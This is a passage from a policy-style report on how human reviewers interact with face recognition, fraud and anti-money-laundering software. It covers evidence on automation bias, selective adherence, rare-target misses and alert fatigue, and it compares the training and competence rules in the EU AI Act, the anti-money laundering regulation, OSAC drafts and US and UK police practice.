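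With the system's help, their accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9%. They switched to a correct answer from the system 1,513 times and to a wrong one 138 times, so its advice helped about eleven times as often as it did harm. They gained most when they had only two seconds to look. But on the pairs the system got wrong, they did worse after seeing its answer than before. Time pressure did not significantly increase this harm, but the system made only two errors at each speed, too few for a sensitive test.

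The participants still did far worse than the system alone, which would have scored 92.3%. They could only fall below that figure by rejecting correct advice, so overall they relied on the system too little, even though they also followed some of its mistakes. A manager who responded to automation bias by telling staff to be more sceptical might therefore lower their accuracy.

Carragher and Hancock (2023) had earlier found the same pattern in five experiments. Their simulated systems, based on a real algorithm's output, made people more accurate, but still less accurate than the system alone. Participants often failed to correct the system's errors, even on pairs that most people judged correctly without help. Hua and colleagues describe another experiment in which the system was never wrong, yet participants still did not score 100%. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm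 teams* found that people trusted such a system more after using it, and that those who did well with its help tended to be good at matching faces already.

The pattern extends beyond face identification. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 review of 106 experiments on people working with AI. The two together typically did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the person, but did better than either alone when the person was better.

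Total accuracy treats all mistakes as equal, so these results don't mean that police should act on every alert without review. Suppose a system produces 1,000 alerts, 990 of them correct, and the reviewer from the earlier example confirms 90% of the correct ones and 35% of the false ones. She prevents about 6.5 mistaken stops but misses 99 people on the watchlist. Her review is worthwhile only if a mistaken stop is at least 15 times as bad as a missed match. Whether it is depends largely on whom the police are looking for, as with the AI Act's two-person rule.

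She might also catch fewer than 65% of the false alerts, because only 1% of the alerts in this example are false. White and colleagues cite laboratory work in which people became worse at spotting mismatched identity photographs when only 10% were mismatched.

One better way to use a reviewer who is less accurate than the software is to collect the two judgements separately and combine them mathematically. Phillips and colleagues (2018), in *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, averaged ratings that examiners and algorithms had produced independently. The best algorithm, from 2017, scored above the median examiner. Combining it with one examiner gave more accurate results than combining two examiners.

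Signal detection theory gives an upper limit for what this can achieve. If two judges make independent errors and each gives a graded rating, the best possible combination has a sensitivity of

d′ combined = √(d′₁² + d′₂²)

An unbiased system that is right on 92.3% of pairs has a d′ of about 2.85. Combining it ideally with a reviewer who is right 80% of the time alone (d′ about 1.68) would give a d′ of about 3.31, or 95% accuracy. With a reviewer who is right 65.3% of the time, like the average participant in the 2025 experiment, accuracy would reach only about 93%. A weak reviewer therefore adds little under this method but does not lower accuracy, whereas the participants who had the final say scored 13 points below the system. The gain would probably be smaller in practice because people and algorithms may find the same faces confusing, as Howard and colleagues point out.

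An average is easier to use in a forensic laboratory than on the street, and it leaves no individual clearly responsible for the decision. A reviewer can contribute more by examining evidence that the software does not have, such as identity documents or an alibi. She can do this without being better than the software at comparing faces, and the software's mistakes about the photographs do not affect that evidence.

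## How reviewers treat risk scores and long alert queues

A bank analyst who doubts a money laundering score of 83 can't check it as directly as a police officer can check a face match by looking at the two photographs again. The analyst may also have dozens of other alerts waiting. Most research on how people handle scores and long queues comes from fraud, policing, medicine and computer security, so applying it to bank analysts takes some inference.

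### The evidence on money laundering analysts

No published controlled experiment appears to have tested how accurately bank analysts judge money laundering alerts. Such an experiment could give analysts the same alerts with and without a score, an explanation or a long queue, and then compare their decisions with known answers.

*Tracing the Shadows* (2026), the closest study to an experiment, tested a different task. Six experienced auditors followed the money from two incidents in which crypto platforms lost $11.6 million and $49 million. Using only public search tools, they needed about 25 minutes for one and 8 minutes for the other, and the researchers report that their own tracing software reduced the time and effort. But the auditors knew from the start that there was stolen money to trace, so the comparison is little evidence of whether they would recognise laundering in an ordinary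 alert.

*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes software in live use at the Singapore bank OCBC that looks for money mules, people whose accounts receive the proceeds of fraud and pass them on. The bank's old rules produced 211 alerts a month, and analysts confirmed 61% of them. The new software produced 302 a month, each with a summary written by a language model, and analysts confirmed 89%. Confirmed mules therefore rose from about 129 to about 269 a month.

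This is probably a real improvement, but a persuasive summary could also lead analysts to confirm more alerts whether or not the customer was a mule. To separate the two effects, the bank would have to show analysts the same alerts with and without the summary.

### Scores and explanations in fraud review

Two experiments tested the same three professional fraud analysts on purchases from a large online retailer. The retailer's software gave each purchase a fraud score, then automatically approved about 82% and rejected about 3%. The analysts judged purchases whose scores fell in the uncertain range between these two groups.

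Jesus, Bento and colleagues (*How can I choose an explainer?*, 2021) first showed the analysts only the purchase details, then added the score, and finally an explanation listing the six features that most influenced the score. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, 2022) repeated the experiment with more purchases, a realistic share of fraud, and the option to escalate a case to a senior analyst. Both teams tried three common methods of producing explanations.

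| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 (about half fraud) | Accuracy, 2022 (15% fraud) | Time per case, 2021 | Time per case, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 62% | 77% | 60 s | 79 s |
| Details and score | 51% | 82% | 45 s | 51 s |
| Details, score and explanation | 57–60% | 81–83% | 43–50 s | 58–67 s |

The score made the analysts faster in both experiments. It reduced their accuracy to about that of a coin toss in the 2021 experiment but raised their accuracy by almost six points in the 2022 experiment. Explanations did not improve accuracy over the score alone by a statistically clear margin in either experiment, and in 2022 they slowed the analysts down.

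Amarasinghe and colleagues also tried fake explanations, which listed either features picked at random or irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an internet address. The analysts rated these as poor information but were about as accurate with them (83% and 81%) as with genuine explanations. Genuine explanations mainly made the analysts more confident. They said they were sure of their decision in 12% of cases with only the details, 24% with the score, and 27% to 36% with a genuine explanation.

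*Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (2021) describes how some banks already give money laundering investigators explanations of this kind. If those investigators react like the fraud analysts, surveying them on whether the explanations help would mostly measure their confidence.

### Why the two experiments disagreed

Part of the fall in accuracy in 2021 came from a difference between the samples. The published error rates imply that fraud made up 46% of the purchases the analysts judged without the score and 53% of those they judged with it. The analysts missed most frauds either way, so the sample with more fraud was harder for them. With an equal mix in both samples, their accuracy would have been 60% without the score and 53% with it, a gap of seven points instead of 11.

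If the analysts had made errors at the same rates with 15% fraud, accuracy in the 2021 results would have been 77% with the details only, 72% with the score and 78–80% with an explanation. The figures for details only and for explanations are close to those of 2022. The score-only figure is ten points lower than in 2022, but it is based on about 200 purchases.

Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that analysts used to seeing little fraud may do worse when half the cases are fraudulent. This could explain poor results in general, but not why the analysts did worst on the score-only cases. Chance may have played a part. Practice may have too, because both experiments introduced the score and the explanations in a fixed order, and the analysts had judged hundreds of purchases by the end. Practice could also explain some of the gain in speed.

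Accuracy is also a poor measure of this work. With 15% of purchases fraudulent, an analyst who approved everything would be right 85% of the time, which is better than every result in the 2022 column. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore calculated the revenue lost to analysts' mistakes as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. Under their assumptions, missing a fraud cost nearly four times as much as blocking a legitimate purchase of the same value.

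By this measure, the analysts lost 9.5% without the score and 8.9% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. They caught about 49% of frauds either way, but they were more accurate with the score because they approved more legitimate purchases. They also spent 28 seconds less on each case.

A bank could not easily repeat this calculation for money laundering because it seldom finds out whether a customer it cleared was a launderer. Retailers eventually learn which purchases were fraudulent because cardholders dispute the charges. There is also no agreed monetary cost for missing a launderer.

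### Advice that fits what the reviewer already believes

Unlike automation bias, selective adherence depends on what the reviewer already believes. She follows the software's advice only when it fits that belief.

In *Just like I thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested more than 100 Dutch police officers with a mock predictive policing system. They varied whether the system's recommendation matched the officers' intuition and whether it came with an explanation. Officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their intuition. Explanations had no effect on their trust.

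It can be reasonable to give more weight to advice that agrees with one's own view, because two sources that agree are more likely to be right than either alone. It does harm when an officer's first view is a prejudice, or when the officer sticks to that view despite contrary advice from much more accurate software. Selten and colleagues point out that officers' discretion might correct faulty recommendations, but may also prevent a fair system from correcting biased officers.

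Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) looked for both biases in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. In three Dutch experiments, participants received advice about invented personnel decisions in schools. The researchers told some that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert.

| Participants | Followed the algorithm more than the expert? | Followed advice more when it fitted a group stereotype? |
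|---|---|---|
| 605 people | No | Not tested |
| 904 people | No | Yes |
| 1,345 civil servants | No | No |

The civil servants took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities' use of an algorithm had led to discrimination. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made the participants more aware of discrimination. This is plausible, but the researchers did not test it. The participants may also have known which answers would look acceptable. The evidence that officials follow advice selectively therefore comes mainly from the police experiment.

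The finding about automation bias is also limited, because this design shows no difference if people rely too heavily on an algorithm and just as heavily on an expert. The face-matching volunteers described earlier responded to labels in this way.

Selective adherence is easy to miss in a bank's statistics. Suppose software recommends escalating 100 alerts about customers with Dutch surnames and 100 about customers with foreign surnames, and is equally accurate for both groups. An analyst escalates 50 of the first group and 80 of the second. Her overall rate of agreement with the software is 65%, so a manager checking for automation bias would see nothing alarming. This pattern could contribute to the high share of foreign-sounding surnames that the Netherlands Court of Audit found in banks' reports, although the auditors did not test for it.

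The two biases need different remedies. Having an analyst judge an alert before she sees the software's recommendation limits automation bias, but it does not correct her prior beliefs and may commit her to them. Telling her to be more sceptical of the software could make the problem worse by giving her a reason to reject advice she dislikes. A bank would do better to compare her decisions across groups of customers, and to leave names and nationalities off the first screen when they have no bearing on the alert. Nobody seems to have tested these measures on anti-money laundering analysts.

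Experts can also use software selectively for good reasons. *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (Woodhams, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) observed six analysts at the UK's National Crime Agency over 16 sessions as they used a tool that ranks past sexual offences by how likely the same person is to have committed them. The analysts often checked the tool's suggestions against a table of the offenders' behaviour that did not depend on the AI. This looks like careful review, although the researchers did not compare suggestions that fitted the analysts' hunches with ones that did not. Every list of 20 offences also contained at least one linked offence, so the sessions could not show what analysts do when a list contains none.

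### Missing what is rare

People searching for something miss it more often when it is rare, even if it is just as visible, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

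Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a single session, where half the images showed cancer, they missed 12%. A research session differs from a working day in other ways too, so rarity may not explain the whole difference.

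The task in *Hacking the Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) was more like a bank's paperwork. Participants handled 300 emails in a simulated office job, some of which were cyberattacks. The attacks were more likely to succeed when they made up 1% of the emails than when they were more common.

Much of the effect comes from a shift in people's response criterion. Suppose an analyst would catch 80% of true alerts and wrongly escalate 20% of false ones if the two were equally common. In a queue of 1,000 alerts with only 43 true ones, she becomes stricter, catching 63% of the true alerts and wrongly escalating 9% of the false ones. Her total mistakes fall from about 200 to about 102 because she makes fewer pointless escalations, which might well please her managers, but she misses about 16 true cases instead of about nine.

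Searching an image is only partly comparable to reviewing bank alerts. Someone searching an image has seconds and must first find the target, whereas an alert already points the bank analyst to the suspicious transactions, and she can ask for documents. But true cases are also rare in her queue. *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022) reports that over 90% of alerts across the banking sector are false. Years of innocent explanations probably influence what analysts count as suspicious, though the size of the effect is unknown.

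For police who review accurate face recognition, the rare event is a false match, so the low-prevalence effect would lead them to confirm it.

### Alert fatigue

Long queues may also wear reviewers down. The research comes mostly from security operations centres, where analysts watch an organisation's computer systems for attacks. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, define alert fatigue by three measurements:

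- the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision;
- the share of harmless alerts that analysts wrongly label as attacks;
- the fall in accuracy over a shift, ΔQ(t) = Q(0) − Q(t), where Q(t) is an analyst's accuracy after t hours.

Fatigue exists when at least one of these exceeds what the organisation tolerates. It differs from the low-prevalence effect, which depends on the proportion of true alerts and can occur in a short queue. An analyst with 400 alerts to review each day could become fatigued even if half of them were true.

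Ndichu and colleagues describe how analysts cope with a constant stream of mostly useless alerts. At one large security centre, only about 0.01% of daily alerts related to a real attack. Analysts write rules that suppress whole categories of alerts, skim by severity, and rely too much on the severity score the tool assigns. The 90-day suppression rule at U.S. Bank had a similar effect, although it was part of how the bank ran its software, not an analyst's shortcut.

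The evidence that fatigue makes analysts less accurate is weaker than the term's popularity suggests. Ndichu and colleagues cite interviews in which analysts said that their judgement suffered, but these interviews did not measure Q(t). Only a few of the 87 core studies in their survey tested a system in a working centre.

The interviews come from *99% False Positives* by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), who surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21. They found that many "false" alarms were technically correct but had a legitimate explanation, like the café owner's festival takings. To avoid such alerts, the software would need more information about the organisation, or in a bank's case the customer, rather than more accurate detection.

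Security analysts differ from bank analysts in ways that could matter. They often have to stop an attack within minutes or hours, and they may see the damage if they fail. Bank analysts usually have longer and may never learn of a missed case, so they have less pressure and less feedback. A bank could measure its own analysts' fatigue by mixing cases with known answers into the queue at different times of day.

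### Checking suggestions and written summaries

Reviewers increasingly check what a machine has written. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested 2,784 online workers in the United States on a simple version of this task. For each of ten tables from company reports, participants decided whether a greenhouse gas emissions figure, supposedly extracted by an AI, was correct. The researchers scored the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

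Half of the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one. This extra work made them less likely to reject figures, so they accepted more wrong ones than the other participants did but also rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), but a statistical model that accounted for differences between participants showed no effect on accuracy.

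If a bank's software recommends closing an alert, and analysts have to explain their decision only when they disagree, they will probably accept more wrong closures. Requiring a short reason for either decision would remove that imbalance.

Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate than those who liked it. But fewer than half answered the questions about their attitudes, and sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no difference. Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so the experiment can't show whether the suggestions helped or harmed.

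Participants caught 82% of figures with mistyped digits and about 77% of those copied from the wrong place in the table, but only 31% of errors that took an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. By analogy, a bank analyst might notice a wrong amount in a summary but accept a wrong conclusion about what a series of payments means.

Studies of case summaries for money laundering analysts have not tested this. In OCBC's system, a model calculates a score from 280 features of the customer and the account. A language model then receives the ten most influential features and turns them into a list of red flags with reasons, under instructions to use nothing else. Zhang and colleagues report that three analysts said the summaries reduced their mental effort.

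Lower effort could mean that the analysts understood the case faster or checked less of it. The instructions should reduce fabrication, but a summary that accurately reflects the model can still mislead, because it will omit an innocent explanation that is not among the ten features.

*Co-Investigator AI* (2025) describes software that drafts the narrative section of suspicious activity reports for investigators to edit. Experts rated its analysis of transactions 3.5 out of 5 on average, a score the paper also presents as 70% effectiveness. These ratings measure experts' opinions of the drafts, not how many mistakes a busy investigator would let through. Nobody appears to have given money laundering analysts summaries with known errors and counted how many they caught.

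### How dispositions return to the software

Many systems learn from their reviewers' decisions. If analysts clear a launderer and the bank trains its next model on their decisions, the model learns to treat similar customers as innocent.

Suppose a bank's software produces 500 alerts about cash deposits and 500 about trade invoices, with 100 launderers in each group. The analysts recognise 90 of the launderers who use cash but only 40 of those who use invoices, because invoices are harder to read. They never report an innocent customer. After the software is retrained on the analysts' decisions, it issues only 250 invoice alerts, which cover 50 launderers.

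| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 1,000 | 750 |
| Launderers confirmed | 130 | 110 |
| Launderers missed, of 200 | 70 | 90 |
| Apparent precision | 13% | 14.7% |

The bank catches 20 fewer launderers, but its statistics improve. The same process can preserve selective adherence. If analysts escalate alerts about foreign customers more readily, a model trained on their decisions may learn to score those customers higher, even without a nationality field, because other data, such as country of residence, can stand in for it.

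Errors could enter OCBC's model through its training data. The bank started with 1,680 customers labelled as mules, on the basis of police seizure orders or analysts' decisions, and 496 labelled as innocent. It then added unlabelled customers until there were five presumed innocents for every mule. That makes 8,400 presumed innocents, about 7,900 of whom had not been labelled through an investigation. Most were probably innocent, but any mules the bank had missed would train the model to classify similar mules as innocent.

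Police orders are a partial safeguard because they do not come from the bank's own analysts, although a bank's report may have prompted the police to investigate. Analysts' decisions on alerts can also affect scores without retraining. OCBC's features include the number of connected customers the bank has named in suspicious transaction reports, so a mistaken report about the café owner could raise his suppliers' scores.

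Language models could also carry past mistakes into new decisions. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) describes a design that gives the model the bank's earlier cases and their dispositions, where available, as evidence for judging a new alert. An alert wrongly closed last year could then support wrongly closing another today, and the analyst might mistake the precedent for independent confirmation. The fraud analysts whom Amarasinghe and colleagues interviewed similarly asked to see how an explanation fitted their organisation's past decisions.

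A bank can weaken the loop by having other staff review a random sample of old cases without seeing the original decisions, and by training the model on the new decision when it differs from the original. *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* describes a bank with a dedicated team that evaluates the alerts its software closes automatically. Such a team can catch errors before they become training data, especially if its members judge each alert without knowing that the software closed it.

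## What rules and draft standards ask of reviewers

Laws and guidance often call for "competent" or "trained" reviewers without saying what they must be able to do. An officer may complete training in facial recognition and still be unable to tell two strangers' faces apart. Some rules require employers to provide evidence that reviewers can do the work, while others require only that staff complete a course.

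### Four parts of competence

The word "competence" can cover four different things:

- knowledge of the subject, such as how people launder money, or how age and camera angle change a face;
- knowledge of the system's limits, including how often it is wrong and in which cases;
- skill at the review itself, meaning the ability to tell correct alerts from false ones;
- authority to reject the system's output, with enough time to use it.

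A reviewer can have three of these and still be of little use. For example, an experienced bank analyst adds little if she must escalate every alert that scores above 80, whatever she finds. The same is true of a police officer who may dismiss any face match but is very poor at comparing faces.

| | Analyst who may not overrule the score | Officer who cannot compare faces |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Knows how launderers use cash businesses | Knows the law on stops and arrests |
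| System's limits | Knows the software overrates seasonal traders | Knows that glare causes false matches |
| Skill at the review | High | Low |
| Authority and time | None for scores above 80 | Full authority until the person leaves |
| When the alert is false | Sees the mistake and escalates anyway | Could dismiss the match but doesn't notice the mistake |

More training would do little to help the analyst correct false alerts. If she recognises 80% of them, but her manager makes an exception for only one in ten of those she recognises, she corrects 8%. Training that raised her recognition rate to 90% would increase this to 9%, whereas permission to close those alerts herself would increase it to 80%. More authority would not help the officer, because he can already reject any match he recognises as false. If he recognises only 10% of false matches, he corrects only 10%.

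The officer and the analyst might both pass a written exam on the software and its risks. The force would have to test the officer on pairs of faces with known answers to find his weakness. The analyst's weakness lies in the bank's procedures, so no test of her abilities would reveal it. An auditor would have to read those procedures and count how many of her objections changed the outcome.

### Two duties in the AI Act

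Article 26(2) of the AI Act requires overseers of high-risk systems to have the necessary competence, training, authority and support, which covers most of the four parts. Because the article lists competence and training separately, a certificate of attendance should not be enough to comply. A force that relied on the officer above would fail the competence requirement, and the analyst's bank would fail the authority requirement if her software were high-risk. The article does not define "support", but it could reasonably include time.

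Competence is hard to prove because the article specifies no test for it, and what is "necessary" depends on the task. A force could therefore cite its training records as evidence of competence until a regulator or court asked for something better.

Article 4 also applies to AI tools outside the high-risk list, such as gunshot detectors. As adopted in 2024, it required organisations to do their best to ensure that staff had sufficient AI literacy. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which also postponed the high-risk duties, replaced this text in July 2026. Organisations must now take measures to "support the development of AI literacy", but need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

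The measures must still take account of what staff already know, where they use the system and on whom. A force that gave its engagement officers the same half-hour video as its payroll staff would struggle to justify that choice. But a force that provided a suitable course would comply even if one officer learned nothing from it. Article 4 also covers people outside the organisation who operate a system on its behalf. An EU customer that relied on a vendor's reviewers, as the schools in Baltimore County did, would probably have to support those reviewers' AI literacy too.

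One argument for the weaker wording is that no employer can guarantee what each person retains from a course. The disclaimer also applies only to "this obligation", so it does not lower the standard in Article 26. But for tools outside the high-risk list, Article 4 is the Act's only rule on what reviewers should know, and it does not require them to be skilled at the review or to have authority.

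More detail may come from the European Commission, which must publish practical examples of how to comply, and from the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states and must adopt recommendations with common objectives.

### The European and international drafts on oversight

Technical standards could make "necessary competence" more precise. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting a series on trustworthy AI, and Part 3, prEN 18229-3, covers human oversight. The German standards body DIN published the draft of Part 3 on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The May draft of Part 1, CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers only logging, although older descriptions place oversight in that part.

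DIN sells the draft but publishes its table of contents, which divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. Other headings include "Reaction timeframe", "Overload and conflict", "Testing for automation bias" and "Training material for designated persons". Remote biometric identification has its own group of headings, including one on the independence of manual reviewers and one on their competency. No heading mentions competency for reviewers of other systems.

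These headings show which subjects the draft covers, but not what it requires. "Testing for automation bias", for example, does not specify who must run the test, on whom, or what result would be good enough. The heading on reviewer competency gives no training hours, exam or pass mark.

StandICT.eu's public abstract, *AI trustworthiness framework*, says the draft is intended mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, in any sector. Its effect on a police force would therefore be largely indirect. In *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (February 2026), the German technical association VDE expected the planned standard to cover the supplier's instructions for use, including the competence that overseers need. If the final text does so, a supplier's instructions might require anyone who checks matches to pass a face comparison test first. The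 force would have to comply, because Article 26 obliges deployers to follow the instructions.

Suppliers would have mixed incentives. A supplier that required six months of training might lose customers to a competitor that required two days. But a strict requirement would also let the supplier blame the police force when a poorly trained officer confirmed a false match.

CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an exceptional procedure to speed up their AI standards. If the public enquiry on a draft has a positive outcome, they skip the formal vote and deal with the comments in the next version. If the draft of Part 3 follows this route, an objection to its competency requirements would not change the first edition.

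An international draft, ISO/IEC DIS 42105, covers the same subject. DIN's *Information technology* (2025) gives the draft's title as guidance for human oversight of AI systems and the end of its public enquiry as 16 February 2026. Such guidance contains recommendations rather than requirements, so a bank could use it to design a review process, but an auditor could not certify the bank's reviewers against it.

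### Training and assessment of bank staff

The main rules for bank analysts are in two articles of the EU's anti-money laundering regulation. Article 12 requires banks to give staff continuing training in how to recognise possible money laundering and what to do about it. Banks must fit the training to each person's function and document it.

Article 13 is closer to a test of competence. The bank must assess each employee's skills, knowledge, expertise and integrity before they start work that directly involves them in compliance. The compliance officer approves the content of the assessment, and the bank must repeat it regularly.

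The bank can choose how to assess skill. It could learn what an applicant knows from her CV and an interview. To test how well she reviews alerts, it could give her 50 old ones and compare her decisions with the right answers. Banks seldom learn which customers were launderers, so the right answers would have to come from cases that independent staff have re-examined, or from invented cases based on known laundering patterns.

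Neither article would help the analyst who must escalate every score above 80, because she could pass each assessment and still have no power to close a false alert. The training duty also does not specifically mention the limits of monitoring software, although Article 4 of the AI Act partly fills this gap if the software uses AI.

### Assessors, reviewers and examiners of faces

Police and border agencies have more detailed guidance on comparing faces. Much of it comes from the Facial Identification Scientific Working Group (FISWG), a body of practitioners. Many agencies treat its training guidelines as best practice. The guidelines cover how to compare faces, how automated systems and cameras work, the anatomy of the face, and the law. OSAC, a forensic standards organisation administered by the US standards institute NIST, is drafting training standards for three roles that FISWG also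 uses.

OSAC's *Guide for Role Based Training in Facial Comparison* (2021) defines roles by task. An assessor makes quick comparisons, for example at a border or in the field. A reviewer usually works through the list of possible matches from a search to produce leads or intelligence. An examiner compares facial features rigorously, often for use in court. By these definitions, a London engagement officer is an assessor, and the Australian passport staff who did no better than students were doing a reviewer's job.

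The draft sets three levels of training. Awareness means general familiarity with a method and its limits. Competency requires people to demonstrate the necessary knowledge and skill before they work independently. Proficiency means the agency keeps testing them afterwards.

| Role | Basics | Practical skills | Processes | Court evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Awareness | Awareness | Awareness | Awareness |
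| Supervisor | Competency | Awareness | Awareness | Awareness |
| Assessor without face recognition software | Awareness | Awareness | Awareness | Awareness |
| Assessor using face recognition software | Competency | Competency | Competency | Awareness |
| Reviewer | Proficiency | Proficiency | Proficiency | Competency |
| Examiner | Proficiency | Proficiency | Proficiency | Proficiency |

Under this scheme, the officer who cannot compare faces should not check live alerts alone, because he could not demonstrate the practical skills. The draft also recommends testing people's natural ability before hiring or training them, which would reveal his weakness earlier. Agencies should do this even without a validated test, though an unvalidated one might reject good candidates and admit poor ones.

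The matrix sets lower levels for supervisors and managers. A supervisor needs only an awareness of practical skills, so a reviewer who rejects a match could report to someone worse at comparing faces. The matrix does not specify whose judgement prevails if they disagree, so an agency that adopted it would have to settle this in its own procedures.

OSAC's *Standard Guide for Mentorship of Facial Comparison Trainees* (2024) proposes at least six months of full-time training under a mentor for reviewers, and 24 months for examiners. A reviewer's mentor should have completed those six months and then worked for another six as a competent reviewer. An examiner's mentor should have at least four years in total.

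The mentoring scheme does not cover assessors because they work quickly and should be able to refer difficult decisions to a higher level. That makes sense at a border, where an officer can take a traveller aside while a specialist looks at the photographs. On a London street, the engagement officer can ask the system operator, but the passer-by may leave before anyone more skilled sees the images. A force that relies on referral therefore needs someone with a reviewer's skills on duty during the operation.

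The International Association for Identification (IAI), a professional body for forensic practitioners, defines "reviewer" and "examiner" slightly differently from OSAC. The IAI calls people who routinely evaluate search results "reviewers", and people who analyse other images, such as stills from security cameras, "examiners". OSAC distinguishes the two mainly by method and purpose. A detective who quickly compares two security stills might therefore be an examiner under the IAI's definition but not under OSAC's. An agency that advertises "examiner" training should specify which tasks the training covers.

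In December 2025, NIST's *Facial & Iris Identification Subcommittee* page listed all of OSAC's training documents as still under development, including separate guides for the three roles and one on proficiency testing. The working title of the assessors' guide refers only to "awareness training", although the 2021 draft calls for assessors who use face recognition to have competency.

### What audits found at American federal agencies

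The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined seven law enforcement agencies' use of commercial and non-profit face search services. Its report *Facial Recognition Services* (2023) found that all seven had started using the services without requiring any training in facial recognition. The six with usable records ran about 60,000 searches while they had no such requirement. Two agencies required training by April 2023.

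The FBI had told internal stakeholders that certain staff must take training to use one of the services, but in practice it only recommended the training. Of the 196 employees who had accessed the service, 10 had completed it. Internal reviewers who checked the service against the FBI's ethical and privacy standards had therefore been relying on training that few users had taken.

The agencies have since tightened their rules. In December 2023, the FBI made training compulsory for staff who use face recognition services and required it to follow FISWG guidance. Homeland Security Investigations, part of the immigration enforcement agency ICE, now gives Clearview AI accounts only to trained staff and checks this every year. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) stopped using the two services GAO had examined. It also introduced a compulsory online course for staff who plan to use any such service,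 covering feature analysis and the difficulties of comparing faces. GAO has closed all its recommendations on training, and the three still open concern privacy.

GAO's audit measured who had completed the training, and its follow-up describes rules and courses rather than test results. If all 196 FBI employees had completed a course, the audit would have found no gap, even if half of them could not compare faces. Some untrained staff may also have been good at the task, so the 60,000 searches are not evidence of 60,000 poor reviews.

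Training that "follows FISWG guidance" can also vary in length. *Facial Examination Introductory Course*, an advertisement from the training company Ideal Innovations, offers a 16-hour lecture-style class and claims that it meets FISWG's minimum for users of a face recognition system. OSAC proposes six months of full-time mentoring for reviewers, which is roughly 1,000 hours. The class and the mentoring serve different purposes, but an agency whose staff had taken only the class could still tell auditors that they had received FISWG-based training.

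The US Department of Justice recommends documented technical and policy training for state and local police. The recommendation is not binding, so a detective's preparation still depends heavily on the department or on terms such as those in the Detroit settlement.

### Guidance for British police

According to the British government factsheet *Police use of facial recognition*, a "specially trained operator" first assesses the results of a retrospective search, and an investigating officer then reviews any match the operator confirms. *Summary* (2025), a report on the accuracy of the search software for the Police National Database, states that all users of the database receive training from the College of Policing. The database holds much more than photographs, so this training may not include a test of face comparison.

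The College's terminology for live facial recognition describes the administrator, who maintains the application, as "specially trained", but defines the engagement officer and the operator only by what they do. Although these definitions are not training rules, the difference is odd because the engagement officer decides whether to approach someone.

Forces also provide their own training. An account of Cheshire's retrospective search scheme, published by the College of Policing, describes training officers and staff as essential. One lesson was that cropping a picture to leave only a few millimetres of background most often produces a successful match. Knowing this may help officers get the right person onto the list more often, but they still need to recognise when the right person is not on it.

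The New Statesman (2026) reported that Thames Valley Police arrested a man named Choudhury after mistaking him for another man of South Asian heritage in CCTV footage. Neville, a trainer, said the force has around 40 trained super-recognisers and consulted none of them before the arrest. He argued that a force can let any officer sign off a face match after basic decision-making training.

Neville trains super-recognisers for the force, so he has an interest in the force using them, and his account of what went wrong is one person's view. The case still illustrates a weakness in rules that require only "human intervention", as the government's Surveillance Camera Code does. An officer with authority but little skill at comparing faces can satisfy such a rule without consulting colleagues who are much better at it. A force could avoid this by requiring a second opinion from one of those colleagues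 before an arrest, at least when the suspect is unlikely to flee.

### Attendance, performance and legal force

Police can also consult the *Toolkit for Responsible AI Innovation in Law Enforcement*, which the international police organisation INTERPOL and the UN crime research institute UNICRI first published in 2023. It is voluntary and written for whole agencies, with principles, a roadmap and questionnaires they can use to assess their own readiness and risks. An agency could use it to find out that it has no training plan for reviewers, but would need another source to decide what the training should cover.

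The table compares the main rules. A dash means that the text, or its public summary, gives no detail.

| Rule | Role covered | Topics | Hours | Test | Refresher | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26(2) | Overseers of high-risk systems | — | — | "Necessary" competence, no set test | — | Binding from December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 4 | Anyone operating AI for an organisation | AI literacy | — | None | — | Binding now |
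| EU anti-money laundering regulation | Bank staff involved in compliance | Recognising and handling suspicious activity | — | Individual assessment, method left to the bank | Continuing training and repeat assessments | Binding from July 2027 |
| OSAC draft, assessors using software | Field and border staff | Comparison basics, tools, processes | — | Competency before independent work | Scheduled testing | Voluntary draft |
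| OSAC drafts, reviewers | Staff who check search results | As above, plus court evidence | 6 months' mentoring | Competency, then proficiency | Scheduled testing | Voluntary drafts |
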